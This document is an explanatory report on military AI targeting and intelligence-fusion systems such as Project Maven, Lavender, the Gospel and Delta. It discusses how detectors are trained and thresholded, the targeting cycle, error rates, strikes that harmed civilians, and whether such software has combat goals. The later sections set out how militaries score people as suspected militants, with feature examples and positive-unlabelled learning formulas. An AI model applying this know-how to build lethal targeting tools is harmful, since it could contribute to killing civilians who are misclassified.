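# AI targeting and intelligence-fusion systems: decision aids or agents with combat goals?

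## What a machine's objective is, and how militaries decide on a strike

AI targeting systems are programs that help armed forces find, identify and rank possible targets and direct weapons at them. They process more drone video, satellite pictures, intercepted calls and radar returns than staff could ever review themselves. Intelligence-fusion systems combine data from many sensors and reports into one account of what is where. Staff often use both kinds of system through a single screen.

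Four systems come up often. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme founded in 2017. Its main software platform, Maven Smart System, shows AI detections on a map from which staff can order a strike. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) helps Israeli intelligence staff build target profiles of fixed objects such as buildings. Lavender helps them build target profiles of people, according to the Mediterranean research institute IEMed (2025). Delta is the Ukrainian forces' system for showing reports from drones, sensors and soldiers on one digital map.

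In a simple case, a drone films a long truck parked beside a barn, and software draws a box around the truck and labels it a missile launcher. An officer looks at the picture, compares the weapons within reach and orders a strike that sets the truck on fire. The US Defense Department's public demonstrations of Maven show something similar. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a yellow box that appears around a possible target. The user then compares weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result.

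The strike on the truck served somebody's goal. The officer plainly had one. Did the software?

### Three things people call "the objective"

"Objective" has at least three meanings in arguments about military AI, and people tend to conflate them.

The training objective is the quantity that a model's training minimises or maximises. To build the truck detector, developers gathered a large set of correctly labelled pictures and adjusted the model's internal numbers until its own labels matched. A common penalty for each picture is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If the picture shows a launcher and the model gives "launcher" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11. At a probability of 0.1, it is about 2.3. Training lowers the average penalty over the whole set. The formula has no term for missiles fired, people killed or ground held,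 and it would work equally well for classifying pictures of non-military objects.

The operating setting is a value that people choose when they put the trained model to use. Suppose the model gives the truck by the barn a score of 0.72. If the threshold for an alert is 0.6, the box appears on the officer's screen. If it is 0.8, no box appears and the officer never looks at the barn, even though the model and the picture are the same. Whoever chose the threshold had to weigh missed launchers against hours wasted on tractors and worse consequences of false alerts. That choice involves a judgment about the war that was not part of the training formula.

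The command objective is what the people in the chain of command are trying to achieve with the system's output, such as stopping missiles from falling on a town for the next three days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the main US manual on targeting, ties a target's importance to what it could contribute to the commander's objectives. Its sample breakdown of a ballistic missile force lists launchers alongside resupply vehicles, fuel stores, weather radars and the road network. A commander might therefore do better to hit the fuel store and leave the truck alone, but the truck detector's output does not reflect that.

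Meeting one of these three objectives doesn't guarantee meeting the others. Suppose the truck really was a launcher, the threshold was sensible and the missile hit, but the attacks on the town continued because the enemy had twenty more launchers. The model did well by its training objective, but the commander still failed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that a mission can hit the right target on time and achieve nothing the commander wanted. If the truck was instead carrying drainpipes, the error would count in training as one bad label among many thousands, but the strike could have killed the driver, and the commander would have to answer for it.

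### Classifiers, decision aids and agents

Like a spam filter, the truck detector is a classifier, which is a model that assigns a label or score to an input and takes no action itself. The spam filter scores a message, and the mail program then moves the message to the junk folder under a rule somebody wrote.

A decision aid is software that informs or recommends a choice but leaves the decision to a person. A route planner is one example, since the driver picks the destination and can ignore the advice. Legal and military writers use the term "AI decision support system". *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision support systems back to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate hand-built decision trees.

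An agent is a system that chooses its actions because of their effects and would choose differently if those effects changed. A program that books a trip is one example. Told to get someone to Lisbon by Friday for under 300 euros, it looks for a flight, finds the cheap one full, tries the train, pays, and checks that the confirmation has arrived. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, gives the everyday sign of an agent, which is that it tries another approach when one fails. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) requires a closed loop, in which the system observes, acts, takes in the result and adjusts what it does next. This excludes a single call to a model and a fixed script that runs the same way whatever happens.

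The last two categories overlap more than the examples suggest, because "decision aid" describes who makes the final choice and "agent" describes how a system arrives at its output. A route planner compares routes by expected arrival time, so it already has some of what makes the booking program an agent. When an army calls a system a decision aid, it tells us who is responsible for the choice but little about how the software works. Similarly, Wood and colleagues want people in these debates to stop using the word "AI" on its own, because a criticism that is right about one type of military system is often wrong about another.

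### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

From here on, this report uses that test for agency, which comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a paper mostly by researchers at the AI company DeepMind. The paper's simplest example of something that is not an agent is a rock that happens to fit a pipe and blocks the water perfectly. If someone widens the pipe, the rock does nothing to keep the water blocked, so it was never trying to block it.

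The paper's example of something that passes is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. Its chance of reaching the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it sets off to the right, and 0.30 if it sets off to the left. If the ice becomes so bad that the mouse slips three times in four, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the new ice will set off to the left in order to land on the right. Its choice depends on what its action will bring about. The mouse needs time to learn because a system that cannot find out that the world has changed cannot show whether it would have adapted.

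Thermostats are harder to classify. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat will still switch the machine on whenever the room is cold, making it colder, so the thermostat alone fails the test. But its designers would have wired it differently had they known about the swap, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about most systems trained by trial and error. Once training ends and the developers freeze the system, it will generally not adapt if its actions start to have different effects, although the training process would have. They think that anyone looking for goal-directed behaviour often has to include the process that created the system.

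If, from tomorrow, every box on the screen led the officer to send food parcels, the detector would still return 0.72 for the same picture of the truck, because none of its inputs carry information about the parcels. The officer and the developers would change course at once, and the developers might well retrain the model to look for hungry people. So the detector fails the test on its own but passes when combined with the people around it. An argument that starts with the detector alone and ends with that combination is no longer about the same thing.

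Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, break the same idea into three conditions. A system must be able to generate actions towards some objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. They treat these conditions as matters of degree, with a self-driving car well above a thermostat and a person well above the car. (Other researchers have proposed formal measures of goal-directedness.) They require only that the system have freedom over its means, so its ends can come from someone else. A combat goal is then an outcome in war, such as a destroyed target or a held position, that a system selects its actions to bring about. It still counts as the system's goal if a general specified it.

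### What the orthogonality thesis claims

People outside defence circles argue about this because of a claim that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom calls the two "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Intelligence here means only skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A highly intelligent machine might have counting the grains of sand on one island as its only final goal. Bostrom allows for a few marginal exceptions, such as a very simple system that might lack the memory to hold very complicated goals.

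This thesis is about what is possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent any particular goal. Which goals developers build in is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on the engineers and their employers. Bostrom notes that if the designers are competent, one can predict something about a system before it exists by knowing who will build it and what they will want it to pursue.

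Someone can accept the thesis and remain unworried, on the grounds that companies want products people will pay for and so will aim for helpful goals, whatever other minds are possible in principle. Armed forces look like the obvious counterexample. They have money and engineers, they want to kill some people and destroy some things, and they already use AI in attacks. If that amounts to building AI with combat goals, then competent developers are already giving machines harmful goals on purpose.

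A system can serve a combat goal without having one, as a rifle sight does. Bostrom notes that for an agent to have a set of motivations at all, they may need to be functionally integrated with its decision-making. An officer's wish to protect a town is integrated with the officer's decisions. To tell whether that wish is also integrated with anything in the software, one has to examine the software part by part.

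### From a sighting to a strike

The parts work within a much older procedure, the kill chain, which is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. They use it mainly for "dynamic targeting", which deals with targets that turn up at short notice, usually within the current 24 hours of operations.

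In the find step, a sensor picks up the truck, and staff decide whether it is worth pursuing now, can wait for the slower process, belongs on the list of protected objects, or needs another look. In the fix step, they turn more sensors on it until they have a positive identification, a location accurate enough for a weapon, and an estimate of how long it will stay put. They then track it, and if they lose it, they generally have to repeat the fix step.

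Most of the deciding happens in the step called "target". Staff check the truck against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. They choose a weapon, estimate the harm to nearby civilians and property, and put an option to someone with the authority to approve it. In the "engage" step, a crew receives the order and carries it out while others keep checking the identification. The "assess" step establishes what the weapon hit and whether to strike again.

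The Joint Chiefs of Staff observe that finding, fixing, tracking and assessing rely on sensors and surveillance, while targeting and engaging require labour, forces and decisions. Image recognition naturally fits the steps that rely on sensors. The Joint Chiefs also note that a single aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons may carry out all six steps, with a much shorter approval process.

Targets that staff know about in advance go through a slower cycle, also in six phases. Suppose the commander wants to strike the fuel store. The commander first sets the objectives and the targeting guidance. Intelligence and targeting staff then develop the target by opening an electronic folder on it, establishing what it does for the enemy, and choosing the points to aim at. Intelligence agencies may vet their work, an optional step that the Joint Chiefs of Staff intend for targets that staff might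 easily have misjudged or that may also have a civilian use. The commander keeps the authority to strike even if the agencies' answer is unfavourable. A validation board or similar body checks the target against the guidance and the law.

Once the fuel store is on the list of valid targets, a subordinate commander can nominate it for attack in a given period. Specialists match weapons to it and estimate the damage to its surroundings, and military lawyers advise. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow a decision on a strike that may kill civilians to rest on numbers alone. The joint force commander, or someone holding delegated authority, then approves, amends or rejects the prioritised list. Units receive orders, plan the mission in detail and carry it out, and staff assess what it achieved. The manual dates from 2018, but officers still learn this scheme. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint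 Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) sets out the same six phases and six steps.

A wrong label near the start of the chain can lead to a strike even when many people are involved, as happened on 28 February 2026. US missiles hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 165 people, most of them children, according to *When Intelligence Fails*, a Just Security legal analysis of the strike. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door. It had been a separate school for about a decade, with a playground visible from space, but the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command reportedly drew up coordinates from that entry without checking it against recent images. *When Intelligence Fails* places the likely failure in target development and points out that a lawyer reviewing the same outdated entry would not have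 caught the error.

Officials said AI was unlikely to be the cause, but Just Security cites reports that investigators were examining whether AI-assisted mapping tools had carried the old label forward or failed to flag it. Whatever part such tools played, an old database entry, which has no goals, was enough to send missiles to a school.

### How good the evidence is

The official US procedure is public, but knowledge of the software is patchier. CSIS draws on the Defense Department's video demonstrations, interviews in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, and unpublished documents from Palantir, which builds and sells the platform. These sources are good evidence of which controls the software has and what they do. They are much weaker evidence of how often the labels are wrong or how closely a tired officer examines the yellow box.

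Similarly, most of what outsiders know about Ukraine's Delta system comes from announcements and demonstrations by the government and the system's developers. A government at war has good reasons to publicise what works and keep quiet about the rest.

Israel is the hardest case. The best-known account of its Lavender system is an April 2024 report in the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine. Intelligence officers told the magazine that checks took seconds and often only confirmed that the target was a man. Fortune (2024) noted that the report doesn't name the officers and that Fortune could not verify their accounts. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used in Gaza, some of them AI, rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

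The IDF (2024), Israel's armed forces, gives a different and fairly detailed account, last updated in October 2026. The IDF says the Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to look into, and Lavender is a database that cross-references existing intelligence on members of armed groups. Under the procedure it describes, an analyst has to identify each target independently, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides on the strike. The IDF denies that either tool generates targets on its own. But the British defence institute RUSI reports that both army sources and the media have credited AI with helping to generate targets far faster than human analysts can. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the rival accounts, finds that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

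The officers and the army agree that software searches intelligence and suggests people and buildings as targets, and that a human approves each strike beforehand, so one can be fairly confident of both points. They disagree about how much checking the officers did before approving. This is partly because the army is describing its rules, while the officers are describing what happened on their shifts. An officer could finish a check in seconds even if the rules required it to be thorough and independent.

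## Recognising military equipment in images

### Project Maven and Google

By 2017 American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. A team working around the clock got through only a fraction of one drone's footage, according to Allen (2017). Much of the work was counting cars and people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet. In April that year Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, founded Project Maven to automate some of these tasks. His memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017), lists object detection, classification and alerts as the first products, for use in the campaign against Islamic State (ISIS).

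Outside experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem with plenty of data, where no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would do little harm. Counting cars seemed to meet these criteria. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* records that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, told a conference that AI would not be selecting targets any time soon.

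Special operators in Somalia, who were among the first users, found the software useless and disconnected it, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on the project. Their opinion improved somewhat after a contractor helped them. During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, but more than half of its detections were wrong.

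Google, an early partner, signed an 18-month contract in September 2017 that let the Pentagon use its AI tools on drone footage (Fortune, 2018). The contract became public the following March. About 4,000 employees then signed a letter saying that "Google should not be in the business of war", according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018), and roughly a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019.

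Google took a while to leave Maven. Its algorithms supported Maven's work in Afghanistan until the contract ran out, and Kraus adds that the Maven team kept using them afterwards. Another company maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work. Google had also promised in 2018 not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, but it dropped that promise less than seven years later. By May 2026 it had a new Pentagon AI contract, and Nolan (2026) judged in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that staff who objected had limited leverage.

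Cukor and the protesters could both have been right, because software that counts cars does not select targets, but a company that supplies it for a war is still in the business of war. Whether the software itself has combat goals depends on how developers build it.

### How developers train a detector

Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years, so this section describes the standard method for object detectors, which may differ in detail from Maven's.

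People first label paused video frames by drawing a rectangle around each object and choosing its class from a fixed list. Maven's first list had 38 classes, which Cukor described as the kinds of things the department needed to detect, especially in the fight against ISIS. By the end of 2017, labellers had marked more than 150,000 images by hand, and the team hoped to reach a million within weeks. The team needed that many because the same truck looks different from another height or angle, or through a worse camera.

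The set also has to include images of tractors, empty barns and bare fields. Shelby Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), writes in *Sensing the Threat* that such negative examples often matter as much as positive ones. The NGA took over Maven's image work in 2023.

The developers then feed the frames to a neural network. For each frame, the network outputs a large number of candidate boxes. Each box consists of four numbers for the positions of its edges and a score for every class on the list, plus one for "background", meaning that nothing of interest is there. Before training, the boxes and scores are close to random. A loss, which is a single number for how wrong the output is, tells the training program which way to adjust the network. In its simplest form it is

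L = L_class + λ × L_box

L_class is the labelling error, the same −ln *p* as in the first section, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct class. L_box is the position error. One way to measure it is to add up the distances in pixels between the four predicted edges and the corresponding edges the labeller drew, though many detectors instead measure how much the two boxes overlap. λ is a weight, chosen by the developers, that sets how much a badly placed box counts compared with a wrong label.

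If the labeller marked the long truck beside the barn as a launcher, and the network gives "launcher" a probability of 0.72, L_class is about 0.33. The predicted box is off by five pixels on the left edge and three at the bottom, so L_box is 8. With λ at 0.05, the loss for this truck is 0.33 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.73. For a candidate box on bare field, the correct class is "background" and the loss is L_class alone, because there is no true box to compare the candidate with.

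The training program calculates how a tiny change in each of the network's internal numbers would affect the loss, then adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over the whole training set many times. The developers then freeze the network and test it on frames kept out of training. In use, the software removes duplicate boxes around the same object and shows only the remaining boxes that score above the confidence threshold.

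### Where to put the threshold

Suppose that the scores are calibrated, which means that of all the objects scored at 0.7, about 70% really are what the label says. Write *p* for the score, C_false for the cost of a false alarm and C_miss for the cost of missing a real launcher. If the software flags the object, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false, because the alarm is false with probability 1 − *p*. If it stays silent, the expected cost is *p* × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when the first figure is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

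*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1 if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9 if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss. The truck at 0.72 appears on the officer's screen only in the first case, although every number inside the network is the same in both.

The rule can also be used in reverse to work out how bad a threshold implies a miss is, relative to a false alarm. A threshold of 0.6 implies that a miss is two thirds as bad, and 0.8 implies that it is a quarter as bad. An officer who picks 0.8 because it "seems to work" has accepted that second ratio, perhaps without noticing.

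The harm from a false alarm depends on what people do with the alert. If an analyst can look at a tractor and dismiss it in ten seconds, a threshold of 0.1 may be sensible, even though about nine in ten of the alerts that only just clear it will be false. But one of the officers in Manson's book described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If people review like that, a false alarm can end in a strike on a farmer, and 0.1 is far too low. The threshold should therefore be higher when reviewers are tired and check alerts less carefully.

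The rule also fails if the scores are wrong. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental targeting AI that was right about 25% of the time while rating its confidence at 90%. It had done well in perfect conditions, but its performance fell sharply after a subtle change, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Simpson blamed the training data. A detector might similarly give a score of 0.95 to a group of objects of which only a quarter are launchers. If the unit using it treats a false alarm as nine times worse than a miss, its threshold is 0.9, so the software flags them all. The expected loss from each flag is 0.75 × 9 = 6.75, against 0.25 for not flagging, so following the rule makes the unit's expected loss 27 times larger.

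Military preferences can also enter through training. Developers who are mainly worried about missing launchers can multiply the penalty for a missed one by nine. In the two-class case, an object with a true 0.1 probability of being a launcher will then tend to score 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 has the same effect as the 0.1 threshold above. Finding out how an army weighs misses against false alarms therefore requires looking at both the training formula and the threshold.

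### How often the detectors are right

In 2024, Bloomberg published Pentagon data showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Livingstone (2026) in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*.

Other accounts of the same data describe the conditions differently. The Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026) gives 60% for a tank in good weather and 30% in snow. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* ties the figure below 30% to desert terrain, where the weather can change a landscape abruptly. But *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, says that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that its success rate dropped elsewhere. These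 last two accounts are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Maven did worst on the terrain its training data covered best. Every version includes the drop, so the 60% is an average over very different conditions.

There seem to be no newer public figures for Maven. Pierson mentions in passing models that outperform human-only workflows, and CSIS describes dramatic improvement in the wider platform since 2024, but neither gives an error rate. Image recognition has improved since then, so the 60% figure is more likely to be too low for today's models than too high.

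Maven reached a higher figure in its first trials, in the Middle East in 2017. According to UAS Vision, the software was right about 60% of the time after a few days and about 80% after just over a week and several updates. The trial covered only people, cars and types of building in video from one small drone, and a score depends heavily on how fine the classes are, so the higher figure doesn't mean that Maven later got worse. Pierson notes that an analyst can often make do with "tank", while targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, and an enemy who modifies the equipment can quickly make those finer labels out of date.

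Ukraine's counterpart is Avengers, an AI system that searches the video feeds connected to the Delta map. In Digital State UA's *Ukraine’s Defence Tech Ecosystem*, the country's defence ministry writes that Avengers picks out 70% of the enemy equipment in the footage, and that it can do so "in as little as 2.2 seconds". James Andreasen, a US Army warrant officer who spent six months with the assistance mission for Ukraine, writes for the Modern War Institute that the ministry's figure is about 2.2 seconds per item. His version makes 2.2 seconds a typical time rather than the best case.

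Delta carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. In September 2024, officials said Avengers was identifying up to 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, the think tank CEPA reports.

The 70% is the software's recall, the share of real targets that it finds. Recall alone is a poor measure of a detector, because one that flagged every object in every frame would have a recall of 100%. Readers also need the precision, the share of alerts that are correct, which the ministry doesn't give.

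Suppose drones film 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. A detector with 70% recall finds 70 of the launchers. If it also flags 2% of the 9,900 other vehicles, it raises 198 false alarms, and only about one alert in four is right. If it flags 0.2%, it raises about 20 false alarms, and nearly four alerts in five are right. Recall is 70% in both cases, so recall alone doesn't show how reliable the alerts are. NGA's director spoke in 2025 of millions of detections a day, according to MeriTalk (2025), and at that volume even small error rates produce many mistakes.

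Kraus's remark that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong is about precision. The 60% figure from 2024 could measure precision, recall or a mixture of the two, since the published accounts refer only to identifying objects "correctly". The comparison with human analysts, who are right 84% of the time, is also less damning than it looks, because analysts never open some of the footage. A detector that finds six in ten launchers in that footage has found six that nobody would have seen, though there is a danger that people will then treat the footage as searched.

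Camouflage also makes recall hard to measure. Somebody has to know how many targets were in the video, and usually a person has found them by eye. If neither the software nor the person notices a tank under netting, it is left out of the figures and doesn't count as a miss. Recall on "visible" equipment can therefore be high while the software finds a much smaller share of all equipment. The ministry says that Avengers can detect camouflaged vehicles even in fog, snow or low light. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets "because they are all still camouflaged". He was talking about his company's own semi-autonomous drones, so this doesn't directly contradict the ministry's claim, but he sells such systems and would gain from a higher number.

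Decoys cause the opposite error. If an inflatable tank looks like a tank from above, a detector that labels it "tank" has done what it was trained to do. Developers can add labelled decoys to the training set, but only of kinds that someone has already identified. In Ukraine, a person reviews each Avengers alert before it goes on the map. Andreasen reports that reviewers classify an object only as far as the evidence allows, sometimes no further than "car" or "unknown".

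A correct label can still lead to a terrible result. In October 2019, during the US raid on the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) takes its account of the detection from Manson's book and the rest largely from Barakat's interviews with the US broadcaster NPR.

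If that account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and an accuracy table would count Barisha as a success. The label "vehicle" does not identify the occupants, and NGA's director told Defense One (2025) that telling combatants from non-combatants takes further layers of data. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in its early years. The number of strikes that used its algorithms remains classified, so outsiders can't work out how much harm it caused either.

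### Does a tank detector have a combat goal?

A detector on its own fails the test for agency in the first section. It doesn't move or fire anything, and because it selects no actions, it can't be selecting them to win a battle.

The same method can also find crops or parked cars, as people who defend the technology often point out. Pierson notes that computer vision is already used around the world for agricultural analysis, logistics and urban mapping. This shows that the method is neutral, and anyone who objected to the method itself would have to object to crop surveys too. But it shows much less about a particular detector. If people chose a network's 38 outputs for the fight against ISIS, it can't count strawberries until somebody labels many examples and retrains it.

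Critics can reply that the list of classes already reflects a military purpose, and they have a point, especially about a label such as "enemy tank". Russia and Ukraine both field the T-72, so a tank's shape doesn't show whether it is an enemy. A labeller had to know whose it was, or go by painted markings or by which side of the front it stood on. Somebody decided that this distinction was worth thousands of hours of labelling, most likely because they wanted to attack one group of tanks and spare the other. The label is therefore good evidence of what the developers and their customers wanted. It also supports the Google employees, whose objection was to what their company was helping to do and didn't depend on the software having aims of its own.

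Recognising tanks doesn't mean that the software has the goal of attacking them. A duck hunter's field guide is written with hunting in mind, covers only the birds that hunters want to shoot, and helps them kill ducks, but the book itself isn't hunting. Labels are also less closely tied to use than the critics' argument requires. Ceasefire monitors could use the same tank detector to check that both armies had pulled back, while at Barisha two deaths followed the use of a label that any car park might use.

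The threshold is a harder case because the rule for setting it weighs consequences, as an agent does when choosing an action for its effects. A person applies the rule beforehand, comparing the expected harm of an alert with the expected harm of no alert, and the software only compares scores with the resulting number. If a column of refugees drives into the area tomorrow, false alarms will become far more harmful, but the software will keep flagging at 0.1 until somebody changes the setting. A program that tracked what followed each alert, estimated the harms itself and adjusted its own threshold would be much closer to having a goal.

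## Scoring people and buildings as targets: Lavender and the Gospel

Software that scores people has to infer from traces such as phone records whether a man belongs to the military wing of Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza and attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. No picture shows membership, so anyone who checks the answer mostly has the same traces to go on. If a labeller is unsure about a truck, someone can look at the picture again. Errors in scoring people are therefore harder to find and count than a truck detector's errors.

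### What officers told journalists about Lavender

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine and its partner site Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to produce targets during the war told Abraham that Lavender analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. They said it rates almost all of them from 1 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants in Hamas or in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Four of the officers said it had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior.

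Lavender began as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had picked and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time. After that, the officers said, the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name, and a check on a junior target took about 20 seconds.

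Later reporting supports the central claim that the army scored people for membership. In December 2024, The Washington Post cited three people familiar with the systems who described such a score, according to a summary in The Jerusalem Post. The New York Times reported on Lavender in April 2025. Both +972 and The Washington Post kept their sources anonymous, so some of the same people may have spoken to both. The Washington Post dates Lavender to 2020, while +972 writes that the army developed it for the current war. Both could be right if the army adapted an older tool.

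### Colonel Yoav's talk

The best evidence of how such a system works is a talk that an Israeli army officer, introduced as "Colonel Yoav", gave at Tel Aviv University in February 2023, eight months before the war. He ran the AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a tool that locates "dangerous people" from a list of people the army has already incriminated. He said it did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators several weeks, according to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*.

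In a summary quoted by The Jerusalem Post, Yoav said his team starts with a group of known members and works out each one's close circle of contacts. The team then calculates "features", which are measurable facts about a person, ranks everyone by them and sets a threshold. Intelligence officers give feedback on the results, which the team uses to improve the algorithm.

In 2021, Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, published a book under a pen name, with a short guide to building a "target machine". The book gives examples of features that can raise a person's rating, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often. Sariel expected such a machine to use hundreds or thousands of features. People would choose them at first, and later the software would find its own.

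This method would give a high rating to a hypothetical civilian who repairs phones in Gaza City, even if every fact it used about him were true. A militant customer added him to a WhatsApp group. He changes handsets every few weeks because he keeps the ones that customers abandon, and one of these used to belong to a Hamas operative.

An officer who investigated the phone repairer might discover his job and mark him as a mistake, which would make the next version of the algorithm slightly less likely to flag phone repairers. Yoav said that his unit had updated its systems 150 times during the ten-day operation in Gaza in May 2021, so it could make corrections quickly. But useful feedback depends on careful checking. If an officer approves the repairer after confirming only that he has a man's voice, and he is added to the training data as a confirmed member, the next version will be more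 likely to flag phone repairers.

Nobody outside the army knows whether approvals of the names Lavender flagged went back into its training data. Noah Sylvia's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* (RUSI, 2024) found no indication of any process for correcting the models during the war.

### Learning when only some members are known

Developers train a spam filter on examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An army looking for militants has a list of known members and a much larger number of people it knows little about, some of whom are members it hasn't found. Nobody has a list of confirmed non-members. Machine-learning researchers call training on this kind of data "learning from positive and unlabelled examples".

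The same difficulty comes up in medicine. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) uses the example of diabetes. Medical records list the patients whom doctors have diagnosed, but many other people have diabetes without knowing it. A model that treated everyone without a diagnosis as healthy would learn to give these people low scores.

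Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, found a simple correction. Developers first train an ordinary classifier to tell labelled people from unlabelled ones. For a person with features *x*, it estimates P(labelled | *x*), the probability that someone with those features is on the list. Only members can be on the list, so

P(labelled | *x*) = P(member | *x*) × P(labelled | member, *x*)

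Now suppose that every member had the same chance of getting onto the list, whatever his features. That chance is *c*, the share of all members whom the army has already labelled, and the equation rearranges to

P(member | *x*) = P(labelled | *x*) / *c*

Say there are 30,000 members and the army knows 6,000 of them, so *c* is 0.2. If the classifier gives the phone repairer a 0.15 probability of being on the list, his estimated probability of being a member is 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.75.

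In practice nobody knows *c*, because nobody knows how many members there are. Elkan and Noto estimate *c* by holding back some labelled examples from training and averaging the classifier's scores for them. In a test on artificial data where the true value was 0.2, they got 0.193 from 20 held-back examples.

Developers who only want a ranking can skip this step, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the order. An army could therefore rank everyone in Gaza without knowing how many militants live there, but it wouldn't know what probability of membership its threshold represented. If the army already knew half of all members, the repairer's score of 0.15 would mean a 30% chance of membership instead of 75%.

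### How the method fails

The formula works only if the known members are a random sample of all members, and in Gaza they almost certainly weren't. A senior officer told +972 that Israel hadn't routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and so didn't know who they were. The list must therefore have over-represented commanders and anyone whose phone data identified them. According to *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018), most data of this type is biased, for instance because the labelled cases were easier to obtain or more obviously positive.

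Bekker and Davis replace *c* with a separate probability of being on the list for each set of features a member might have. Suppose that 10,000 of the 30,000 members phone each other constantly, and the army has labelled half of them. The other 20,000 rarely use a phone, and the army has labelled one in twenty of them. That still makes 6,000 known members and an overall *c* of 0.2.

The phone repairer resembles the talkative members, so the correct divisor for his score of 0.15 is 0.5, which gives a 30% chance of membership. A quiet gunman with a score of 0.04 resembles the members who rarely phone, so his correct divisor is 0.05, which gives 80%. Using a single *c* of 0.2 for both men gives the repairer 75% and the gunman 20%. The bias reverses the two men's order, so the ranking is as unreliable as the probabilities.

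Developers can correct for this only if they know something about how people got onto the list. Bekker and Davis point out that someone may be unlabelled either because he is unlikely to be a member or because the labellers were unlikely to find members like him, and developers can't tell which from the data alone. Their experiments also found that wrongly assuming a random sample made classifiers worse. Researchers are still working on the problem, which *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, a 2025 conference paper, describes as particularly challenging.

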